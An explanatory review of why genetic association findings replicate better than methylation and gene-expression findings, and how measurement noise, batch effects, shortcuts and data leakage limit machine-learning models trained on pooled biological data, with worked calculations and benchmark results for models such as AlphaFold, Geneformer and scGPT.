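- *LabWAS* tested known variants for laboratory results, such as blood sugar, taken from hospital records. It replicated 982 of 1,313 (74.8 percent), with statistical power as the main limit.
- *Novel Parkinson’s Disease Genetic Risk Factors Within and Across European Populations* recovered 66 of 78, 10 of 11 and 65 of 78 regions from three earlier studies at the strict threshold. Most of the missing regions passed a looser one.
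- *Replication of Known and Identification of Novel Associations in Biobank-Scale Datasets* puts the share of published associations that later studies rediscover at the strict threshold at only 40 percent.

*High Trans-ethnic Replicability of GWAS Results Implies Common Causal Variants* (Marigorta and Navarro, 2013) provides the best evidence that most failures to replicate reflect low statistical power. Marigorta and Navarro collected attempts to replicate variants associated with 28 diseases and calculated how many should have succeeded given each study's size. For 168 attempts in people of European ancestry, they expected about 149 successes and found 147.

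Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, reviewed 332 GWAS of quantitative traits and found that most papers gave too little information to evaluate. Findings in the rest replicated less often than expected, even after a correction for the winner's curse, partly because papers reported the maximum size of the replication sample instead of the number of people measured for each variant.

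Generalising findings to other ancestries is harder. The table compares Marigorta and Navarro's counts with those from All of Us, a US programme that Bick, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) describe in *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program*.

| Ancestry of the people tested | Marigorta and Navarro | Bick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| European | 155 of 181 (86%) | 1,064 of 1,421 (75%) |
| East Asian | 103 of 225 (46%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
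| African | 7 of 73 (10%) | 18 of 25 (72%) |

The columns measure different things. Marigorta and Navarro took variants discovered mainly in Europeans and tested them in other populations, including in small studies. When they kept only the East Asian attempts with at least 80 percent power, the success rate rose to 77 percent, and effect sizes in Europeans and East Asians were closely correlated (0.82). Low power cannot explain the result for African Americans, because about 43 successes were expected at the studies' actual power and there were seven. A variant in a GWAS is usually only a marker for an unknown causal variant nearby, and people of African ancestry inherit DNA in shorter blocks, so the marker and the causal variant may no longer be inherited together. Bick and colleagues counted only well-powered tests and used associations published for each ancestry group, so their figures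 are closer to a measure of replication.

The depression study had the same problem. Its genetic score explained 5.8 percent of the variation in risk among people of European ancestry, but in the largest African-ancestry sample, a version of the score explained under 0.2 percent and was not associated with depression.

GWAS findings replicate well enough that researchers can use them to check other data. The All of Us test uses a list of 5,879 published associations from 523 studies. Researchers at Vanderbilt developed the list and first tried it on four biobanks, which pair DNA with medical records. When they deliberately corrupted the data, the replication rate fell sharply (VUMC News, 2023). A biobank that fails to replicate well-established associations probably has a problem in its records. Epigenomics and gene expression research have no comparable list of well-established findings.

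### Methylation probes that disagree with themselves

Most studies of DNA methylation in people use chips with hundreds of thousands of probes, each measuring one site in the genome. In *Patterns of Reliability*, Sugden, Hannon and colleagues (2020) measured the same DNA from 350 British 18-year-olds on the widely used 450K chip and on its successor, EPIC. They calculated the reliability of 438,593 probes, which is the share of the variation in a probe's measurements that comes from real differences between samples rather than measurement error. The average was 0.21 and the median 0.09, where anything below 0.4 is by convention poor.

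Some of this might come from comparing two chip designs, but when 28 samples were run twice on the newer chip, the median rose only to 0.26.

An accurate probe can still have low reliability if people differ little at the site it measures. If a site is about 98 percent methylated in everyone, an error of one percentage point is enough to hide the real differences between people. A sample of people who are all the same age will also show less real variation than the general population. But Sugden and colleagues found that many probes were unreliable even where methylation varied from person to person.

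One analysis tested how probe reliability affects replication, using 22 studies that compared methylation in smokers and people who had never smoked. Smoking has some of the strongest known effects on the epigenome. Among the 3,724 probes that at least one study had linked to smoking, those with a reliability above 0.75 appeared, with the effect in the same direction, in a median of 15 of the 22 studies, compared with a median of one for those below 0.4.

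Random measurement error makes real links harder to detect, but it does not make an individual false link more likely to pass a threshold. A probe with a reliability of 0.2 needs about five times as many people as a perfect probe to show the same association. In the search for 100 real links among a million, cutting the power from 80 to 10 percent would reduce the real findings from 80 to 10, while the number of false ones would stay at 49,995.

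### Clocks that give one blood sample two ages

An epigenetic clock is a formula that estimates a person's age, or risk of death, from methylation at a selection of sites, usually a few hundred. Researchers use clocks to test whether a diet or a drug slows ageing. *A computational solution for bolstering reliability of epigenetic clocks* (Higgins-Chen, Thrush and colleagues, 2022) examined 36 blood samples that a laboratory had measured twice. For six well-known clocks, the median gap between the two readings of a sample ranged from 0.9 to 2.4 years, depending on the clock, and the largest gap from 4.5 to 8.6 years. In a single patient, a gap of two years can easily hide or mimic the effect of a treatment that lowers epigenetic age by that amount.

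Higgins-Chen and colleagues dropped the unreliable sites from PhenoAge, the clock with the widest gaps, and trained it again. The best version discarded 80 percent of the sites and was only modestly better, with some gaps still exceeding four years.

What worked was using far more sites. Tens of thousands of them change together with age, and the usual training method picks a few as representatives, along with whatever noise each one carries. Higgins-Chen and colleagues instead summarised 78,464 sites by their principal components and trained clocks on those. Errors at individual sites are mostly unrelated to one another and largely cancel. The median gap for PhenoAge fell from 2.4 to 0.6 years and the largest from 8.6 to 1.6. (Two of the researchers have licensed related clocks to a company.)

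An independent test had mixed results. *A SuperLearner-based pipeline for the development of DNA methylation-derived predictors* rebuilt one clock in this way, and on 11 duplicated samples the average gap shrank from 1.25 to 0.29 years. On another 128 duplicated samples, however, the rebuilt clock's average error was about 3.6 years, compared with 2.6 for the original.

An epigenetic clock can also give consistent readings of the same sample without being biologically reliable. *Biological Versus Technical Reliability of Epigenetic Clocks* compared 18 clocks on both kinds of reliability. Nearly all did well on technical reliability and much worse on biological reliability, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.02). Some widely used clocks, including DunedinPACE, had excellent technical reliability but were biologically unreliable. Clocks built on principal components did comparatively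 well on both.

### Blood cells and the search for disease marks

Blood is a mixture of cell types with different methylation patterns, so a difference between two blood samples can come from the mixture or from methylation within the cells. Gene counts in bulk RNA-seq are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a site is methylated in 90 percent of neutrophils, which fight bacteria, and in 20 percent of lymphocytes, another kind of white blood cell. If a healthy person's white cells are 60 percent neutrophils and 40 percent lymphocytes, the site will be 62 percent methylated in their blood sample. In a patient with an infection and a 70 to 30 mixture, it will be 69 percent methylated, although methylation is the same within each cell type.

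Methylation differences that arise because inflammation changes the mix of cell types replicate very well, because the next group of patients will have inflammation too. Analysts can estimate the proportions of the main cell types from the methylation data and adjust for them, but errors in the estimates make the adjustment less accurate.

In depression, too, replicable methylation sites have been much harder to find than DNA variants. Shen, Barbu and colleagues (2025), in *A methylome-wide association study of major depression*, note that earlier methylation findings have not been widely replicated. They pooled 18 studies with 24,754 people, 5,443 of whom had had depression, and found 15 sites associated with depression in their basic model. Earlier work had linked five of them to C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation in the blood, so those five may reflect inflammation, or something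 that accompanies it, more than depression itself.

Shen and colleagues used their results to classify people in a separate sample and scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5. The genetic score from the 2025 GWAS reached 0.625 in European samples, though the comparison is a little unfair because the GWAS had over 100 times as many cases. Shen and colleagues also used genetic variants to look for sites whose methylation might help cause depression. They found 23, and seven replicated in an independent dataset.

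Bioinformaticians applied the same quality checks to the vertebrate protein-binding ChIP-seq datasets that GEO, a public archive, held in 2012. They rated 55 percent as highly successful, about 25 percent as intermediate and 20 percent as poor. Some control samples, which should have shown no binding, had peaks much like those of a successful experiment. Methods have improved since then, but the datasets are still in the archive.

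### Gene expression and single cells

Gene expression studies often agree on broad patterns but disagree on details. In *Reassessment of Reliability and Reproducibility for Triple-Negative Breast Cancer Subtyping*, Yu, Liu and Chen (2022) grouped 457 public tumour samples by gene expression, independently grouped another 165, and found the same four subtypes in both sets. They also sorted tumours into an older set of breast cancer subtypes using three published gene lists. About 20 percent of the samples changed to a completely different subtype depending on the list. The subtypes may be real, but a patient's label can depend on which gene list a laboratory uses.

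In single-cell studies of brain disease, treating every cell as an independent observation greatly overstates the sample size, because cells from the same donor resemble each other. The first such study of Alzheimer's disease, published in 2019, compared about 80,000 cells from 48 people, half of them with signs of the disease. How much researchers can learn about Alzheimer's from these data depends mainly on the number of donors.

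Suppose a study has 1,000 cells per donor and 5 percent of the variation in a gene's activity comes from differences between donors. The true variance of each donor's average is then about 51 times (1 + 999 × 0.05) what a test assumes if it treats the cells as independent. A threshold meant to flag 5 percent of unchanged genes as changed would flag about 78 percent. Testing batch-corrected data as if it had never had batches is a smaller version of the same mistake.

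A later reanalysis of the 2019 data applied stricter quality control, pooled each donor's cells before testing, and found 549 times fewer changed genes at the same nominal error rate. Most of the original list therefore had weak support, though more genes may change in Alzheimer's disease than the reanalysis found, because 48 donors give little power to detect them. A broader comparison of single-cell studies found that gene lists from individual Alzheimer's and schizophrenia studies carried over poorly to other studies of the same disease, while those for Parkinson's disease, Huntington's disease and COVID-19 carried over moderately well.

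### Drug responses

The Connectivity Map is a public collection that records how gene expression in cultured cells changes after treatment with a drug. Researchers search it for drugs whose effect is the opposite of a disease's expression pattern. The first generation, from 2006, used microarrays. The second is far larger, with over a million profiles, and saves money by measuring 978 genes and inferring most of the others.

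One test is to take a drug's pattern from the first generation and search for it in the second, where the same drug should rank near the top. It did so in 17 percent of searches, partly because repeated experiments within each generation also disagreed about which genes had changed. Results replicated better for drugs with strong effects on cells, so the collection is more trustworthy for those drugs.

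The Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia and Genomics of Drug Sensitivity in Cancer are two large screens of cancer cell lines. In a 2013 comparison of the 15 drugs both had tested, their gene expression data agreed well but their drug responses agreed poorly. The teams behind the screens replied in 2015 that the agreement was substantial once the analysis took into account that many cancer drugs act on a particular mutation and affect only a few cell lines.

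Suppose, for example, that both screens test a drug on 100 cell lines and agree perfectly on the five that respond. The other 95 do not respond, so the small differences between them are noise, and each screen ranks them in a random order. The rank correlation between the screens will be only about 0.14, although both give the same answer about which cancers the drug might treat.

This is a good defence for drugs of that kind, but not for drugs that kill most cell lines to varying degrees. For those drugs the ranking of cell lines carries real information, so a low correlation means that the measurements disagree. The screens had also used different tests to count surviving cells. A model trained to pick out the few strong responders would have a more consistent target than one trained to predict the exact response of every line, which would learn a good deal of noise.

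A gene-expression signature that replicates may still not help patients. *Epigenetic biomarkers in inflammatory bowel diseases* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern of gene activity in certain immune cells that seemed to predict how severe a patient's Crohn's disease would become. In the prospective PROFILE trial, using the pattern to choose treatment did not improve patients' outcomes.

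### What separates the fields that replicate

Sample size and strict thresholds explain much of the gap in replication between GWAS and candidate-gene studies, which use the same kind of data, but less of the gap between GWAS and epigenomics. Shen and colleagues pooled 18 epigenomic studies and used a strict threshold, but their results were still barely better than guessing.

Genetic findings replicate better than methylation or expression findings partly because genetic variants can be measured more accurately. When Bick and colleagues sequenced reference samples whose genomes were already known, they found over 98.7 percent of the single-letter variants, and more than 99.9 percent of the variants they reported were correct. Measurements of methylation at individual sites and expression of individual genes are far less accurate.

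DNA variants are also less prone to confounding than expression or methylation data. People inherit them at conception and carry them in nearly every cell, so illness, medication and changes in the mixture of blood cells don't alter them. The main confounder in a GWAS is ancestry, which the analyst can estimate from the genotypes. In an expression or methylation study, the confounders include the cell mixture, the patient's medication, the time of the blood draw and the day the laboratory processed the sample, and archives often record none of them.

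GWAS researchers also made replication in a second sample a normal part of publishing a result, and they share statistics for every variant they test, including those with no detected association. The candidate-gene field published only its successes, so later researchers cannot work out how many tests failed.

Someone searching public expression or methylation data can easily set a strict significance threshold, count donors instead of cells, and hold back whole studies for replication. Pooling studies increases the sample size where their designs allow it. Unrecorded confounders are much harder to deal with, and they are the ones most likely to produce false findings that replicate.

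## How data errors limit a learning system

Unrecorded confounders mislead a model in training much as they mislead a researcher running a statistical test. Developers often hope scale will overcome such problems, because larger datasets and networks have reliably improved AI models of text and images. Scale removes some kinds of error from biological data but not others, and a few small calculations show which.

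### What more cells can average out

Suppose a model has to learn the average activity of a gene in some cell type from m batches with k cells in each. Every batch shifts all its cells by some random amount, and each cell also varies on its own. The variance of the estimate is

variance = (batch variance / m) + (cell variance / mk)

The table uses a batch variance of 0.1 and a cell variance of 1.

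| Batches | Cells per batch | Total cells | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.006 |

Cells from the same batch share the same shift, so doubling the number of cells has no visible effect on the variance of the estimate, whereas doubling the number of batches halves it. A thousand cells from 20 batches give a better estimate than two million cells from 10. The number of independent donors and laboratories is therefore a better guide than the number of cells to what a model can learn from a single-cell database.

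The formula assumes that the shifts differ at random from batch to batch. If every laboratory uses a kit that lowers the gene's reading by 0.2, the estimate is off by 0.2, however many batches there are. That adds 0.04 to the average squared error, four times as much as all the other error in the first row.

Repeated values can also mislead the people who score models. In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026), Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues examined software that compares predicted with real gene activity after researchers switch off a gene. Many models predict one profile for each switched-off gene, and the software copies it once for every real cell before running a statistical test. Comparing 100 copies with 100 untreated cells multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6. A statistic of 1, which is not significant, becomes 7.6, which would occur by chance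 less than once in a trillion tests. Across 620.9 million pairs of switched-off genes and measured genes, 67.1 percent of the predicted changes passed as significant.

### The noise ceiling

Random error in the test data limits a model's score, even if the model is perfect. Write each measurement as Y = T + E, where T is the true value and E is random error unrelated to it. Reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of Y. If a laboratory measures a set of samples twice, the two sets of results share T but not E, so the correlation between them equals the reliability. A perfect model predicts T exactly, and its correlation with the measurements is

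corr(T, Y) = var(T) / √(var(T) × var(Y)) = √(var(T) / var(Y)) = √reliability

If replicate measurements correlate at 0.64, a model that predicts the true values perfectly will correlate with single measurements at √0.64, or 0.8. This limit is called the noise ceiling, and more training data cannot raise it because the error is in the test measurements. Averaging four replicates per test sample reduces the error variance from 0.36 to 0.09 of the original total variance and raises the ceiling to √(0.64/0.73), or 0.94.

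Some benchmarks report R², the share of the variance in the measurements that a model explains. The ceiling on R² is the reliability, 0.64 in this example. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, cite evidence that researchers who model brain recordings often mistake this ceiling for the highest possible correlation. They also found that the usual methods of estimating the ceiling set it too low in various settings, for example when the true response changes between repeats, and this makes models look closer to the limit than they are.

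The same confusion may affect genomics. *Massively parallel characterization of transcriptional regulatory elements* measured how strongly hundreds of thousands of DNA sequences switch on a gene in three types of cell. Its best model predicted the results from sequence with a correlation of about 0.83, described in the paper as comparable to the assay's noise. Replicates correlated at 0.94 in one cell type and 0.76 in the other two. The limit on a model's correlation with a single replicate is the square root of these figures, 0.97 and 0.87, and the limit is higher still for scores averaged over the three replicates. The model therefore had room to improve, which fits the paper's finding that more training data would probably still help.

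Replicates from one laboratory share its systematic errors, so the calculation counts those errors as part of the true value. The ceiling can be much lower for data from many laboratories. *Lo-Hi* (2023), a benchmark for drug discovery, cites figures for how much the measured potency of the same drug against the same protein varies. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is 0.20 within one laboratory (a typical discrepancy of 1.6-fold) and 0.68 in ChEMBL, a public database of results from many laboratories (nearly fivefold). If the true potencies in a test set have a standard deviation of 1 on that scale, the ceiling is 0.98 for single-laboratory data and 0.83 for ChEMBL data.

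Knowing the highest score that noise in the data allows helps a developer decide whether to clean the data or improve the model. In *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise*, Li, Zrimec and colleagues (2019) predicted the temperature at which 5,343 enzymes work best. The recorded temperatures had a standard deviation of 16.32°C, and that of the noise was 7.84°C, based on repeated experiments, so the ceiling for R² was 1 − (7.84/16.32)², or 0.77. Their best model reached 0.42. Adding the temperature at which the source organism grows as an input raised R² to 0.56, even though it meant dropping about 45 percent of the enzymes. Removing doubtful records as well raised it only to 0.61, and without the new input, cleaning did not help.

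Many models in biology are also still far below the accuracy that noise in their data would allow. *AssayBench* (2026) tested how well language models predict which genes matter most in laboratory screens. The top genes from one run of a screen predicted those from a repeat run almost twice as well as the best language model did.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for a reason unrelated to the biology. Suppose ten laboratories each contribute 1,000 blood samples. In five of them, 90 percent of the samples come from patients, and in the other five, 10 percent do. A model that learns only to recognise the laboratory can be right 90 percent of the time by guessing that laboratory's more common group. If the real signs of the disease would support only 70 percent accuracy, training will favour the shortcut. Another million samples from the same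 ten laboratories would reinforce it.

Such shortcuts are available in current data on lipid nanoparticles, the fatty particles that carry RNA into cells in some COVID-19 vaccines. *Lipid Nanoparticle Database towards structure-function modeling and data-driven design* (Collins, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gathers results on 19,528 formulations from 42 publications. In its map of the formulations by similarity, the clusters largely match the source publications.

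Collins and colleagues interpret this apparent batch effect as a sign that each study explored its own family of lipids. The effects of laboratory and chemistry are therefore confounded. If one study's particles deliver RNA well, the cause may be the lipids, the cells, the dose or the imaging equipment. A neural network can infer from a lipid's structure which study it probably came from, and then predict that study's typical result.

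Collins and colleagues blocked the simplest version of this shortcut by rescaling each study's results to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model then gains nothing by predicting a study's average. But the rescaling, like mean-centring, also removes real differences between studies.

Pooling still helped their network, which did better when trained on many studies than on one. Expanding the collection from 8,727 formulations to 19,528 improved its predictions on five of seven test sets. But on one study left out of training, its predictions correlated with the results at only 0.104. Noise alone probably does not explain this. A physical simulation of the lipid membranes, which needs no training data, correlated at 0.53 with the same study's results, although only for the 34 simulated formulations that formed stable membranes. Milić, Savić and colleagues (2026), in *Lipid Nanoparticles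 for Gene Therapy*, conclude that fragmented training data, biased towards certain outcomes, limits accuracy in this field more than algorithm design does.

### Data leakage

Data leakage means that information about the test data reaches the model during training. It often happens when a developer sets aside a random tenth of the samples for testing. In the example of the ten laboratories, every laboratory then has samples on both sides of the split, and the model that recognises laboratories scores 90 percent. If the developer instead holds out whole laboratories, their signatures are absent from the training data and the model scores about 50 percent, no better than guessing. Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014) warned researchers who combine public datasets about this problem in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*.

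Two studies measured how much a stricter split between training and test data lowers the score on real data. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) predicted whether ovarian cancer patients would survive three years from the gene expression of 2,015 tumours in 14 studies. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient from one group above a random patient from the other, so guessing scores 0.5. *Refnd* (2026) predicted how strongly short proteins kill microbes, and its strict split kept similar sequences on the same side of the split.

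| Task | Model | Random split | Strict split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer survival (ranking score) | Linear | 0.717 | 0.682 |
| Antimicrobial strength (correlation) | Linear | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Antimicrobial strength (correlation) | Neural network | 0.66 | 0.51 |

In the ovarian data, the random split overstated the model's advantage over guessing by about a fifth (0.217 against 0.182). It also understated how much performance varied between test sets, with a standard deviation of 0.025, compared with 0.079 when each test set was a whole study. In the antimicrobial data, the neural network seemed clearly better than the linear model, but its advantage disappeared under the strict split. More flexible models are often better at exploiting leakage, so a test with leakage can rank the wrong model first.

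Leakage can also occur before the split, if a developer normalises the whole table or selects promising genes from it, as happened with the normalised TCGA microbe counts. It can produce a good score even when no gene is linked to the outcome. Korkmaz simulated such data, made the outcome more common in some batches, and gave the model each batch's average outcome as an extra variable. The model scored about 0.72, slightly higher than the ovarian model's score on real tumours.

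Holding out whole studies does not guarantee a clean test, because the same patient's tumour may appear in two studies. In a split that held out whole studies, Korkmaz searched for nearly identical expression profiles and found 21,435 pairs with one profile in the training set and the other in the test set. That is about 21 partners per tumour, so most of the pairs are probably similar tumours rather than duplicates. The count also depends heavily on the similarity threshold.

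How strictly to separate training data from test data depends on how people will use the model. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines leakage relative to the intended use. If a hospital network wants a model only for its own scanners and laboratories, it is reasonable to train and test on samples from all of them, as long as each patient's samples stay on one side of the split. A model meant for any hospital needs a test on hospitals it has not seen, and a model meant to judge new designs needs a test on unfamiliar designs. The model in *Predicting nanoparticle tumor delivery efficiency using explainable machine learning* did considerably worse on unfamiliar nanoparticles than a split by individual rows had suggested.

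### How measurement noise slows learning

Random noise in the training data also affects how much a model can learn. Gowri, Sadalski and colleagues (2025), in *A measurement noise scaling law for cellular representation learning*, measured this effect by training 1,670 models on deliberately degraded data. For single-cell data, they discarded some of the RNA molecules counted in each cell, trained a model to compress each cell's data into a short list of numbers, and tested how much that list revealed about something withheld from the model, such as the age of the embryo the cell came from. They measured this information in bits, where one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely options.

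The results followed a single formula:

I = I_max − ½ log₂[(x + 1) / (x + 2^(−2 × I_max))]

Here I is the information the model captures, I_max is what it would capture from noiseless measurements, and x is the quality of the data relative to the model's tolerance for noise. For single-cell data, x is proportional to the number of RNA molecules counted per cell. A model with an I_max of 2 bits captures 0.62 bits at x = 0.1, 1.54 bits at x = 1 and 1.94 bits at x = 10. The first tenfold increase in x adds 0.92 bits, and the second adds 0.40.

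None of the single-cell models had a wide range of noise levels over which extra noise did no harm. Adding cells soon brought little benefit. Most models came within one bit of their limit with fewer than 10,000 cells, while the datasets held between about 68,000 and 10 million. Gowri and colleagues estimate that counting more molecules per cell would noticeably improve the results of scVI, the network that compresses cells for batch correction, on three of four tasks. The existing data were already good enough for the fourth, the age of mouse embryos.

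By contrast, a protein language model lost almost no performance until about one amino acid in 1,000 was wrong, a far higher error rate than that of modern sequencing. Measurement noise therefore matters little for sequence models, but wrong labels and contamination can still harm them.

Gowri and colleagues trained only small models of a few designs, and they did not vary the amount and quality of the data together. Discarding molecules imitates only random loss. The formula also does not cover batch effects, which add a false signal rather than weakening the real one evenly.

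### How many wrong labels a network tolerates

Neural networks can learn from labels that are mostly wrong, if the errors are random. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) trained networks on images of handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The networks still recognised more than 90 percent of the digits. On a set of small photographs in ten categories, networks trained with 10 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one classified over 85 percent correctly.

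If images of the digit 7 have 100 random labels for every correct one, about 10 of the random labels will also be "7". The label "7" then appears about 11 times and every other digit about 10 times, so the correct label is still the most common. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that certain networks can reach the best possible accuracy, given enough data, as long as the share of wrong labels stays below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of categories. This limit is 90 percent for ten digits but only 50 percent for a choice between patient and healthy.

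If images are labeled with the correct digit only 11 times for every 10 times they are labeled with a particular wrong one, a network needs roughly 8,500 labels for images of the same kind before the correct digit leads by two standard errors. Image collections can supply that many labels, but a study of a rare disease cannot.

The proof also requires errors to be spread evenly over the wrong categories. When software copies wrong names between related proteins, the errors cluster instead, so results from randomly mislabelled images are a poor guide to how well protein models tolerate these errors.

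### Can a large model subtract the laboratory?

A large enough model may be able to learn some of what each laboratory does to its data and allow for it. Training on thousands of studies gives a network healthy liver samples from many laboratories, and differences between those samples that don't come from the donors are probably technical. Networks can often identify the laboratory from the data alone. The gains that Collins and colleagues got from pooling also suggest that models can learn something general across laboratories with different methods.

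A model can recognise which laboratory produced a measurement without being able to identify which differences the laboratory caused. It can separate laboratory effects from real differences between samples only if the laboratories measured comparable samples. When laboratory and sample type are fully confounded, a bigger network does no better than any other software. Lipid nanoparticle studies have little overlap because each tested mostly its own lipids.

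The model also needs accurate metadata. Suppose one laboratory reads 100 and another 130 for the same tissue, with equal numbers of samples, and a tenth of the records name the wrong laboratory. The samples recorded under the first laboratory then average 103 and those under the second 127. A model that uses these records to correct for the difference will subtract 24 instead of 30 from samples recorded under the second laboratory. Correctly recorded samples from that laboratory will remain 6 too high, and those recorded under the first will get no correction and remain 30 too high. Adding a million samples with the same error rate would not reduce these errors. A network might detect a misfiled sample if the laboratory's signature is strong, but no similar signal would reveal a missing dose or disease stage. Korkmaz points out that if depositors leave out a relevant grouping, no check on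 the finished model can reconstruct it.

Collins and colleagues recorded experimental conditions, such as dose and solvent, and gave them to their model, but they say this only partly removes the differences between laboratories.

New laboratories pose a separate problem, because training on thousands of others can teach a model the usual size of a laboratory's shift but not its direction. With a batch variance of 0.1, a typical laboratory shifts a gene's measured value by about 0.32, up or down. If a disease changes that value by 0.3, the model cannot tell a patient from a healthy person in a new laboratory's data by this gene alone until someone there has measured a sample with a known value. Collins and colleagues propose such a reference for their field, with every laboratory including a standard particle in its screens, such as the formulation of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine.

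## Tests of models trained on pooled biological data

Some models trained on pooled data have changed how biologists work, while others barely outperform a simple average. The number of measurements does not explain the difference. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures, a problem biologists had struggled with for half a century, from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive with a little over 250,000 entries. Single-cell archives hold hundreds of times as many cells as the PDB has entries, yet models trained on tens of millions of those cells often do no better than methods that run on a laptop.

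### Protein structure and DNA sequence

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the position of each atom in a folded protein from the protein's amino acid sequence. Its main test was CASP14 in 2020, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Cai and colleagues describe its accuracy there as near-experimental. Nobody could have trained on the answers, so the usual kinds of data leakage cannot explain that accuracy.

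The PDB suits this kind of learning because every entry records the positions of atoms in space, whichever laboratory did the work. Chemistry also fixes the lengths and angles of the bonds between atoms, so software can flag an implausible structure without anyone repeating the experiment. Software has no comparable rule for flagging a gene count that is 30 percent too high.

The other advantage comes from evolution. When two amino acids with opposite charges touch in a folded protein, a mutation that reverses one charge may make the protein fall apart unless the other charge reverses too. The two positions therefore tend to change together across thousands of species. AlphaFold compares the sequences of related proteins and can infer from these paired changes which parts touch. A sequencing mistake in one species does little harm because the pattern is drawn from many others.

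The same redundancy helps models predict whether a mutation is harmful. EVE learns from related sequences alone which amino acids evolution has tolerated at each position, and it matched or beat models trained on labelled variants at separating harmful human variants from benign ones. GPN-MSA, a DNA model that uses the aligned genomes of 100 vertebrates, predicted harmful variants better than models that use one sequence at a time. On ProteinGym, a collection of more than 200 experiments that each measured many mutants of a protein, the predictions of such models agree only moderately with the measurements, and larger models are not consistently better.

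AlphaGenome, also from Google DeepMind, reads up to a million DNA letters and predicts what laboratory assays would measure along them, including gene expression, protein binding and how open the DNA is. Its training data came largely from consortia such as ENCODE and GTEx. Many batch effects do little harm because the model learns by comparing many places in the genome within the same experiment, and an error that raises all the measurements together has little effect on that comparison. Errors that depend on the sequence are a bigger problem. For example, the enzymes used to find open DNA cut some sequences more readily than others, and a smaller model called ChromBPNet estimates this bias separately so that it isn't mistaken for biology.

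Both models do worse on questions that their data hardly cover. AlphaFold2 largely fails to predict how a single destabilising mutation disrupts a structure. Enformer, a forerunner of AlphaGenome, predicts activity along the genome well but explains little of the difference in gene expression between people, and often gets the direction of that difference wrong. Cai and colleagues cite 2026 work by Tu, Spiro and colleagues that found the same weakness in AlphaGenome. A plausible reason is that these models learn mostly from differences between places in one reference genome, which are far larger than the differences between two people at the same place.

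### Single-cell models used as they come

Single-cell data have neither advantage. Laboratories share no fixed unit for gene counts, and there is no set of relatives whose data could outweigh a bad measurement.

In *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025) tested Geneformer and scGPT "zero-shot", meaning without further training. Biologists exploring a new tissue often need to use models this way because they have no labels to train on. Geneformer was trained on 27.4 million human cells and the main version of scGPT on 33 million. Kedzierska and colleagues ran both models on five datasets, from the pancreas, blood, immune cells across tissues and many organs, and checked whether the embeddings (the models' numerical summaries of cells) grouped cells of the same type together.

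Both foundation models scored lower overall than two established batch-correction methods, Harmony and scVI, and lower than the simpler approach of keeping only the 2,000 genes whose activity varies most. scGPT came first on one blood dataset but trailed Harmony and scVI on the others. Two of the five datasets had been in scGPT's training data, but this did not give it a consistent advantage.

The models did not handle batch effects well either. Batch explained a larger share of the variation in Geneformer's embeddings than in the original data. scGPT did better than Harmony and scVI on the two datasets where batches also differed by donor, but it had already been trained on both. The comparison favours the older methods in one respect, since they trained on each test dataset and received its batch labels. Kedzierska and colleagues argue that this is fair because a laboratory can run them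 with little computing power.

They also compared versions of scGPT trained on different collections:

- 814,000 kidney cells
- 10.3 million blood and bone marrow cells
- 33 million cells from many tissues, including those in the two smaller collections

All three trained models usually beat an untrained copy of the network, so the training helped. But the model trained on the largest collection did slightly worse than the one trained on the blood collection, even on tissues other than blood.

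In *Consequences of training data composition for deep learning models in single-cell biology*, Nadig, Thoutam and colleagues studied the effect of training data more directly by training models on different mixtures of cells related to blood formation. The cells came from adult and developing tissue, diseases and perturbation experiments (in which researchers change a gene or add a drug). The models generalised poorly to cell types missing from the training data. Adding cancer cells to a healthy collection did not necessarily help with cancer cells the model had not seen. Adding an atlas of embryonic stem cells as they turned into other types did help with unfamiliar cells, perhaps because such an atlas includes many intermediate states that adult tissue lacks.

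Foundation models are more useful when a few labels exist. A benchmark from January 2026, *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking*, also found that they rarely beat strong classical methods zero-shot. But when users had just one labelled cell of each type, many of the models' embeddings worked better than the raw gene counts. Laboratory experiments have also supported some of the treatment targets for heart muscle disease that Geneformer's developers identified by simulating gene deletions in heart cells.

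### Predicting the effect of changing a gene

Many developers want a model that predicts how changing one gene affects a cell, which would save much laboratory work. The data come from Perturb-seq, in which researchers use CRISPR to turn a chosen gene up or down in each cell and then measure the cell's gene expression.

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models, including Geneformer and scGPT, and two other deep models. The first task used data from a leukaemia cell line in which researchers had raised the expression of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. They trained the models on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then had them predict the results for the other half.

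The "additive" baseline adds the effects of changing each gene alone and uses no data on pairs. If turning up gene A raises some third gene by 1 unit and turning up gene B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5 for both together. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline. In the full data, about 5,000 of 124,000 combinations departed from the additive prediction, and no model identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT and two other foundation models were the same whichever gene had been changed.

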